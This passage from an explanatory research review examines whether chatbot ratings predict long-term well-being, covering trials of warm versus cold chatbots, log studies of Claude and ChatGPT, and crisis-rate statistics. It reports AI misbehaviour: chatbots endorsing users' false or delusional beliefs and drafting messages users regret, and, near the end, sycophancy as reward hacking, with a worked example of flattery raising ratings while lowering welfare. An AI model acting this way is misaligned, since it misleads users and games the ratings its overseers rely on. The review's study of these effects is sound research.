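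In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the versions and answered another survey about a month later. Comparing the two studies helps show which effects depend on repeated use.

### What happened over twenty conversations

After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. The main analysis compares the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). In the first conversation, the warm versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

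Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over 19 further conversations, the warm versions lost about 3.2 points and the cold versions gained about 3.6, so the lead shrank slightly more because people came to like the cold versions better. A company that had only the first ratings would have correctly chosen the warm versions as the higher rated on this measure, but would have overestimated their later lead almost threefold.

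Although the appeal of a first conversation can be misleading, ratings of helpfulness were fairly stable. Users rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones throughout the month. They also preferred a moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) to the warmest one, which may have seemed overfamiliar.

To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were over for the week. This separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster the warmer the version was, but people's sense of being understood by the chatbot and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week.

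Distress rose as enjoyment fell, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people wanted the chatbot more each week while liking it less. The rise in distress came mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot altogether. People can feel sad that something is over without having a strong urge to continue it.

People's ratings of how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future come closer to measuring what they wanted. After a month of use, these ratings were about 6 points higher among people who had used a warm version than among those who had used a cold one. In the single-session study, the difference a month later was about 1 point and could easily be due to chance. One conversation was enough to show the warm versions' appeal, but it produced no clear lasting change in what people wanted.

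The other measure was whether people would give up unpaid time to say goodbye to their AI. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to do so. After a month of conversations, 44 percent accepted. The odds were about twice those after a single session, which implies that roughly 28 percent of the single-session group said goodbye. People were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions as a group than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of those people may only have been polite or curious.

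The moderately warm version was the most engaging and also produced the most attachment and the most interest in future AI companionship, so first impressions did predict attachment to some extent. A company that regards attachment as a risk should look more closely at a friendly chatbot that gets unusually high ratings. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking, and the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, not far from the moderately warm version.

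### How strong is the evidence for "wanting more, liking less"?

Averages can hide people who develop a problem, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

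Twenty-three percent of people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers call signals of dependency formation. Many people would show this pattern by coincidence. Wanting rose in 68 percent of people and liking fell in 41 percent, so if the two changes were unrelated, 0.68 × 0.41, or 28 percent, would show both. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

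The classification also uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose enjoyment fell and sadness rose by half a point counts the same as someone with much larger changes. The estimate of wanting rests on only four weekly answers per person, including one from the unusual final week. The statistical model also pulls individual estimates toward the average trend, which was upward.

Comparing the versions gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. People with warm versions were more likely to fit the profile. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine:

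number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The result was 23, meaning one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Risks of about 25 percent and 21 percent, for example, would give this result. (It is a coincidence that 23 is also the percentage of people with the profile.)

The test behind this number was one-sided, so it counted only differences in the predicted direction. Its p-value was 0.025, so a difference at least this large in that direction would arise 2.5 percent of the time if the versions had the same effect. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published figures imply a plausible range from no extra cases to about one for every 12 people. The evidence is stronger when emotional conversations with warm versions are compared with political conversations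 with cold versions. In that comparison, the researchers found one extra case for every 11 people, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002.

Neither number is evidence that repetition caused the pattern. People who had a single conversation have no trajectory to classify, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Both studies recruited from the same pool, so the two groups were probably similar, but people who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from people who agree to do it once. The comparison of goodbye rates has the same problem.

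It is also a stretch to call these cases harm, because the classification doesn't consider whether people's relationships, obligations or well-being suffered.

### Health after a month

Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires to measure depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. After a month, users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

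By these intervals, the warm versions are unlikely to have lowered average emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations, or average social health by more than 0.02, compared with the cold versions. They are also unlikely to have improved either by much. The warm versions' 11-point lead in the first conversation therefore predicted almost nothing about average health a month later. The helpfulness ratings, which did not differ between the versions, would have been a better predictor, although one match could be luck.

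People felt slightly happier right after talking with a warm version of the chatbot than with a cold one. This advantage shrank during the month and didn't lead to better health.

The conversation topic that made the better first impression had slightly worse effects after a month. In the first session, people who discussed their emotional lives rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging and 3.9 points more likeable than people who discussed politics. By the end of the month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse, a difference too small to notice in one person.

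People who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for a month were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the results don't show that these conversations hurt anyone. Those who discussed politics for a month seemed to be better off than the one-session group by about 0.09 standard deviations, though the published interval runs from 0.08 to 0.25 and may contain a misprint. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of something more beneficial. That is plausible, but it depends on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned.

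### Two papers about the same 981 people

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI also followed people for four weeks. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

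The paper's conclusions have changed since its first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025). That version reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that the advantage faded among heavy users. It also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness while tending to reduce dependence. The latest version, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so citing this trial as evidence that voice makes people less lonely means relying on a result the researchers no longer report.

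The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out a small one. With roughly 330 people per topic, this trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or less, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week flattery trial. Everyone in this trial also used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

Both versions of the paper report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use is harmful, though many people have taken it that way. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start partly deals with this, but it doesn't account for later events. Suppose Maya's closest friend moves abroad in the second week. Maya becomes lonelier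 and spends more time with the chatbot, so loneliness and use rise together in the data even if the chatbot has no effect on her, or helps a little. Heavy use may be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause the harm.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from this trial, a 28-day study with 981 people, and refers readers to Fang and colleagues for the remaining results. Because both papers report on the same trial, agreement between them isn't a replication.

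The new outcome is whom people said they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They answered separately for an AI and a human, so they could choose both. Over the month, the share choosing an AI rose from 25 to 32 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82 to 77 percent. The change depended on the assigned topic.

| Assigned topic | Chose an AI, start | Chose an AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
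|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The assigned conditions did affect what people said they wanted. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm versions and emotional topics increased interest in future AI companionship without any detectable benefit to health. In both trials, a month of use changed people's stated preferences more clearly than it changed how they were doing.

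However, the groups differed before the conversations began: 32 percent of the personal group chose an AI, compared with 20 percent of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 200 trials. Exclusions may explain the gap. Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who missed too many tasks or used the chatbot too little. If different kinds of people were left out of different groups, the groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers adjusted for people's initial choices, which helps with that difference but not with others they didn't measure.

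The outcome is also a stated preference. Nobody recorded whether people in the personal group later called their friends less often.

### Companionship, personalization and coaching

Dedicated companion apps might have stronger effects than a general chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

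With about 90 people in each group and no adjustment for starting scores, this trial had a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is twice the flattery trial's effect on social satisfaction. But unlike the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, it included a group randomly assigned to an activity without AI.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had more impact on their social lives. The measure of impact counts good and bad effects alike, so this finding is not evidence of harm. People rated the effect on a 7-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the researchers used the distance from the neutral midpoint, |rating − 4|, so ratings of 1 and 7 both count as an impact of 3. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike,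 so people who are open to being influenced may have been more likely both to see it that way and to report more impact.

Many chatbots now remember personal details, which could make them more appealing over time. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of each person's answers to a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. The trial lasted only five days, so it is weak evidence about a month of use, but it shows that first reactions can change within days.

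All three groups in Akbulut and colleagues' study felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the rising ratings might partly reflect people getting used to the tasks. Personalization made no detectable difference to any of these trends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory also had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot.

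The first session gave a misleading impression of how willing people would later be to take advice. Users of both personalized chatbots were initially about 0.4 standard deviations less inclined to follow advice than users of the ordinary one, but the gap narrowed over the week for the questionnaire-based version. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information about users in the first session, so its instructions to personalize must have caused their initial reluctance.

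After five days, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on survey answers makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, and so a less natural substitute for a friend. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits other signs that advice from an AI can affect how people feel about turning to each other.

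*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* compared ratings with what people did. Over six weeks, each participant in the trial used three versions of an exercise coach, a week at a time. One version was instructed to be unempathetic, one had no special training in empathy, and one was guided by a model of how health professionals respond to patients.

| Version | Usefulness (out of 5) | Intention to follow advice (out of 5) | Daily steps |
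|---|---|---|---|
| Unempathetic | 4.06 | 4.36 | 4,741 |
| Standard | 3.96 | 4.33 | 5,217 |
| Empathetic | 3.87 | 4.23 | 4,885 |

At face value, people walked least with the version they rated highest. But none of the differences in ratings or step counts was statistically significant, people reported their own step counts, and the analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who started. The effect of one week's coach may also have carried over into the next week. People's intention to follow advice was lower on average with the empathetic coach, but there was some evidence that it grew faster. The sample is too small to justify preferring either coach, but the result is a reason to run a larger trial.

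### Compared with what?

A chatbot can look harmless in one trial and harmful in another only because the trials compared it with different things. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with different degrees of warmth. That comparison can help a developer choose a personality for a chatbot it has already decided to release, but it doesn't show whether someone should use a chatbot at all.

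Even if a warm chatbot and a cold one do equally well, people might be more or less lonely with either than with no chatbot. The most precise result in this section, the lack of a difference in health between warm and cold versions, is compatible with both possibilities.

Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result depends on what the comparison group does instead. The blogger benmtappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the alternative activity can change the direction of the result as well as its size. The essay describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and didn't fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore looked helpful compared with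 YouTube and about as helpful as a stranger, but the experiment didn't compare it with time spent with a friend.

The essay makes a similar point about Therabot, a chatbot that experts designed to treat mental illness. Over four weeks, it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, so the comparison may have overstated the chatbot's benefit. It is still the right comparison for someone who would otherwise have spent those weeks waiting for a therapist.

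The other experiments by Shi and colleagues show how much results can depend on what the AI is compared with. The researchers asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. This seems to show that one conversation made people much keener on AI.

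Most of the gap between the groups came from people turning away from AI after talking to a person. In that group, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62 to 46 percent. Among people who talked to an AI, about 68 percent had preferred one beforehand, and that share hardly changed. This is more hopeful than the headline figure, since even a brief chat with a stranger changed some people's minds.

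Preferences also depend on which human someone has in mind. In these experiments, most people preferred an AI to a stranger. At the start of the month-long trial, 82 percent said they would choose a human and 25 percent an AI. Participants could choose both, which explains part of the difference, but the question didn't say that the human would be a stranger, and many were probably thinking of a friend or partner. A chatbot that compares well with a stranger may still be a poor substitute for someone close, such as Maya's sister.

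People's preferences affected the ratings too. Those who had wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a stranger, but those who had wanted a person and got an AI mostly did not. An AI judge found no difference in how empathetic the chatbot had been toward the two groups, so the higher ratings seem to have come from the users. A rating study that recruits people who are keen to talk to a chatbot may therefore overstate how well it would serve someone who turns to it because no one else is available.

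To find the effect on users as a whole, researchers need to know what chatbot use replaces and how often. In its simplest form,

average effect = Σ (share of use that replaces an activity × effect compared with that activity).

Suppose using a chatbot leaves people 3 points less lonely than watching videos would, but 5 points lonelier than seeing a friend would. If 70 percent of chatbot use replaces videos and 30 percent replaces friends, the average effect on loneliness is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 5 = −0.6, a small benefit. If the split is even, the effect is +1, a small harm. The chatbot and any rating of its transcripts are the same in both cases.

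None of these trials measured that split. It probably differs between people, since someone with many friends has more to lose by spending an evening with a chatbot than someone who would otherwise have been alone. It may also change as chatbots spread. The same essay notes that the friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot too.

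## What do records and surveys of ordinary use show?

Participants in trials talk to a chatbot because researchers ask them to, usually for a set number of minutes. Ordinary users decide when to open it and what to tell it, and some turn to it during a crisis. Field logs, or records of real conversations, include these crisis conversations. Companies also have enough logs to find problems that might never occur among a few thousand volunteers.

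But nobody randomly assigned these users to a chatbot, so if heavy users are doing badly, they may have been doing badly before they sought it out (a selection effect).

### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or does next.

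Claude might distort Maya's view of reality by agreeing that her sister forgot the birthday on purpose. It might distort her value judgments if she asks which of them is the bad sister and accepts its answer. It might distort her actions if it writes a message ending the relationship and she sends that message word for word.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233, or about 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

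| Kind | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Chatbot supports questionable beliefs | Chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | User regularly asks the chatbot what is right or wrong | User systematically hands moral judgment to it | None found |
| Action distortion | User regularly delegates significant decisions | User delegates many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% of conversations |

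Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, occurring in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the 0.076 percent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of the total. When Claude distorted reality, it usually endorsed something the user already believed, most often about what was going on in someone else's mind. Endorsing Maya's suspicion about her sister would be typical.

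Opus also rated four things that might make users easier to harm: distress or other vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. The more severe each of the four was, the more common signs of potential and actual distortion were.

These rates depend on how accurately the AI model, Opus, rated the conversations. To check this, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy because each scale has only four levels, and a case rated moderate by one and severe by the other still counts as within one level.

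If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to just 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations it read, those mistakes would amount to 0.07 percent of all 1.5 million, nearly the whole reported rate. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out such an error rate. The first filter also missed cases. In a test on other conversations, it removed about 12 percent of those that the full classifiers rated as having at least moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise, so it is safer to conclude that severe cases are rare than to rely on any particular rate.

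The logs also don't show whether Claude caused users' beliefs to become distorted or whether those users were already prone to it. In conversations with reality distortion potential, users most often sought confirmation of a belief and built on it once Claude agreed, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Claude may have strengthened these beliefs, but some users might have become just as convinced by talking to a friend or reading a web forum. The logs contain no version of the same conversation in which Claude disagreed.

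### When a rating can register harm

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with at least moderate potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar within each subject area, so it didn't arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

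If users had noticed the potential for harm and disliked it, they would presumably have rated these conversations lower. Among conversations in which harm seemed to have happened, approval was above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they appeared to have acted against their own values.

The difference makes sense because people with a false belief usually don't know it is false. Most users who seemed to have adopted one still held it at the end of the conversation, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Users who regretted their actions had often sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude wrote. When the other person blocked them or the argument got worse, they had a reason to blame Claude.

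A user's rating can reflect harm only if the user has already noticed the harm and connected it with the chatbot. If Claude convinces Maya that her sister forgot on purpose, Maya may give it a thumbs up for its insight. She may later give it a thumbs down if she sends the message Claude wrote and her sister replies in tears, but only if she goes back to the conversation.

However, the method partly produces this contrast. Opus inferred harm from what users wrote, counting remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief and "it wasn't me" as signs of a regretted action. People who write the first kind of remark are naturally more likely to press thumbs up than people who write the second. Someone who followed bad advice and never realized it probably wouldn't be in the regretful group, so the low approval in that group isn't evidence that ratings reveal most harmful actions.

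Approval was also below average where Opus detected actual value judgment distortion. That result deserves little weight because the researchers had found no confirmed example to test the classifier on.

The higher approval for conversations with disempowerment potential has other possible explanations. Users who choose to leave a rating may differ from those who don't. A rating also applies to the whole conversation, so a user might press thumbs up because of an hour of useful advice on other matters. Length could also matter, because people probably continue conversations they enjoy, and longer conversations give a classifier more opportunities to find something worrying.

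These users also did not see an alternative reply. Maya might have liked the affirming reply but preferred one that asked about her sister's week. The high approval shows that people often like conversations with disempowerment potential, but not that they would choose them over better ones.

Trends in rated conversations can depend on who chooses to leave a rating. Disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings. For example, as chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about errors. Emotional conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common in overall use.

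Finally, Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. If Maya regrets her message a week later and tells a friend, or asks in a new chat how to apologize, the record of the first conversation still shows a satisfied user. Warning signs can also be spread across conversations. OpenAI points out that a request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside the same person's earlier messages.

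### The preference-model experiment

Human ratings also shape the preference models that developers use to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models would favour disempowering replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a request that invited a disempowering reply, such as a plea to confirm a belief, and kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled every reply as disempowering or not.

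The researchers used best-of-N sampling. They took N of the replies to a conversation and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. As N grows, there are more replies to choose from, so the model's scores have more influence on the result.

Suppose half the replies are disempowering and a preference model picks from five at a time (N = 5). A model that avoided disempowering replies whenever possible would pick one only when all five were disempowering, which happens about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). A model that picked a disempowering reply whenever possible would do so about 97 percent of the time. A model whose choices were unrelated to disempowerment would pick a disempowering reply half the time, whatever the value of N.

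The preference model in the experiment behaved much like the indifferent one. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as N grew. This is less worrying than the users' ratings, which might suggest that a preference model would favour such replies. But it also means that training for harmlessness hadn't made the model reliably score them lower.

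The average could stay the same even if the model favoured disempowering replies to some requests and avoided them for others. Opus also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, which would make any real preference harder to detect. Because the researchers had selected especially tempting invented requests, the result may not apply to ordinary conversations.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

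For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT followed individual users from one conversation to the next. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect 25 emotional cues, such as a user expressing loneliness or ChatGPT using a pet name.

The researchers focused on two groups of people who spoke with ChatGPT aloud in its Advanced Voice Mode. The first group was randomly chosen voice users, and the second was heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

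Emotional cues were more common among heavy users, but still rare for most of them. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, a typical cue appeared in less than 1 percent of most people's conversations. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most of them did not. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detected something real. But calling a chatbot a friend isn't a harm, and people who answer a pop-up may not be typical users.

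For each heavy user with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given cue. Over the three-month study, the trend was flat or falling for most of these users but rising for a small group. People entered the heavy-use group on an unusually busy day, which for some may also have been an unusually emotional one, so some decline would be likely regardless of ChatGPT's effect.

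The rising group is more worrying, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in these people's lives caused the rise. Their paper also covers the trial by Fang and colleagues, which can't show the cause either because it had no group without a chatbot.

### How many users show signs of a crisis?

The October 2025 estimates given earlier appear to be the most recent crisis rates OpenAI has published. The table adds OpenAI's figures for messages, and its last column shows calculations by the technology newsletter Platformer, based on 800 million weekly users.

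| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two figures for suicide measure slightly different things. The share of users counts only people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

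None of these rates can be compared directly with the rates for Claude, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of users. Suppose 1,000 people have 10 conversations each in a week, and 10 of the 10,000 conversations are worrying. The rate per conversation is 0.1 percent, but the share of users affected could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if one person has all 10, to 1 percent, if 10 people have one each. The concentration that Phang and colleagues found suggests that the share of users may often be closer to the lower figure.

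These numbers may have grown since 2025. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from October 2026, gives a total of 1.2 billion users. If all of them used ChatGPT every week and the rates had stayed the same, about 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both assumptions are doubtful, so these are only rough estimates.

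ChatGPT's replies have probably changed too. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported on more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and simulated users in crisis. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but still sometimes had trouble with stories and role-play about suicide. Better replies may help people already in crisis, but a test with simulated users can't show how many real users are in crisis or what happens to them afterwards.

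According to more recent OpenAI figures, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2 percent of teenagers interact with ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Session length is useful for finding heavy users, but it does not distinguish three hours of homework from three hours of talk about self-harm.

The crisis rates don't show whether ChatGPT causes crises, because people already in despair may turn to it. Even a rise in the rates wouldn't show this, because people might have become more willing to tell a chatbot how they feel.

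### A year with Character.AI

Repeated surveys of the same people can at least show who was already struggling at the start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for *Living with AI Companions*, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much users had made the chatbots part of their daily lives, whether they used the chatbots for companionship, and how much they told the chatbots about themselves. They measured well-being with a standard questionnaire.

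People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to do so a year later, and also to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. But intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use. The coefficient was −0.03 and could easily be due to chance. The results for companionship and confiding were similar.

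Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so later, and intensive later use went with lower well-being. The combined coefficient was −0.03, so someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route.

The paper's subtitle says that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the second survey measured both later use and later well-being. As in the month-long ChatGPT trial, an event between the surveys, such as losing a job, could have made people both unhappier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

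The same problem affects the finding that heavier users spent less time with other people in person, a difference that largely accounted for the link between chatbot use and well-being. Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people may have turned to the chatbot because their friends were no longer around. The researchers adjusted for initial well-being, so the panel data separate cause from selection better than the logs do, but still only partly.

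About 63 percent of the original participants didn't complete the second survey. The study would understate how badly users were doing if the people who fared worst were less likely to return, or overstate it if people who had stopped using the app and felt better were less likely to return. Everyone used Character.AI at the start, so the study had no comparison group of people who had never used it.

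None of these studies directly tests whether a one-shot rating predicts a later outcome. Sharma and colleagues had ratings of conversations but didn't know what happened to people afterward. Zhang and colleagues knew how people were doing a year later, but their analysis didn't include ratings of conversations.

### Looking for one case in a thousand

Rare harms would be hard to find even if raters were good at recognizing them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A rater or an automated test flags 80 percent of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90 percent of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 10,070 alarms, or about 0.8 percent, would be right. In general,

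share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × rate) / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)].

For half the alarms to be right, the test would have to leave about 99.92 percent of harmless conversations unflagged. Even if a second reader with the same accuracy reviewed every alarm and made independent mistakes, only about 6 percent of the conversations that both flagged would be harmful. In practice, two readers often make the same mistakes. Even the clinicians who reviewed difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

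A much larger share of the same test's alarms would be correct where harm is more common. If 8 percent of conversations about relationships have at least moderate disempowerment potential, as the Claude data suggest, about 41 percent of the test's alarms in those conversations would be correct.

A small study can also miss a rare harm because no case happens to be in it. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing no harmful conversation at all. Finding none therefore doesn't show that the rate is zero. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the rate, *r*, at which 500 harmless conversations in a row would happen 5 percent of the time:

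(1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

If a sample of conversations contains no harmful cases, dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives an approximate upper limit on the rate of harm, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations with no harmful case, and a way of judging them that never missed one. An upper limit of 0.6% would allow for as many as 600,000 harmful conversations a day on a chatbot that has 100 million.

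False alarms make it even harder to compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose one version causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 2. The test described above would flag 10.07 percent of the first version's conversations and 10.14 percent of the second's. Researchers would need about 2.9 million conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They would need about 23,500 with each if the test made no mistakes.

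Average satisfaction would hardly change either, even if every harmed user noticed the harm and rated the chatbot honestly. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 1,000, who rates it 0 out of 10, while everyone else rates it 8. The average falls by only 0.008 points, and a slightly friendlier tone could raise it by more than that.

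## What happens when chatbots are trained and released on the strength of ratings?

Ratings that fairly reflect how much a chatbot helps people can stop doing so once a developer trains the chatbot to earn high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways its developers didn't intend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a major example.

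### A worked example

Suppose replies differ in two independent qualities, helpfulness (H) and flattery (F), each with a standard deviation of 1. Raters like both equally, but flattery does users half as much harm as helpfulness does them good:

rating = H + F

welfare = H − ½F

The correlation between rating and welfare is their covariance divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The table shows this correlation for these replies, then for a chatbot whose training has raised flattery's standard deviation to 2, and so its variance to 4.

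| | Flattery's standard deviation is 1 | Flattery's standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of rating | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Variance of welfare | 1 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25 | 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 |
| Covariance | 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 | 1 − ½ × 4 = −1 |
| Correlation | 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25) = +0.32 | −1 / √(5 × 2) = −0.32 |

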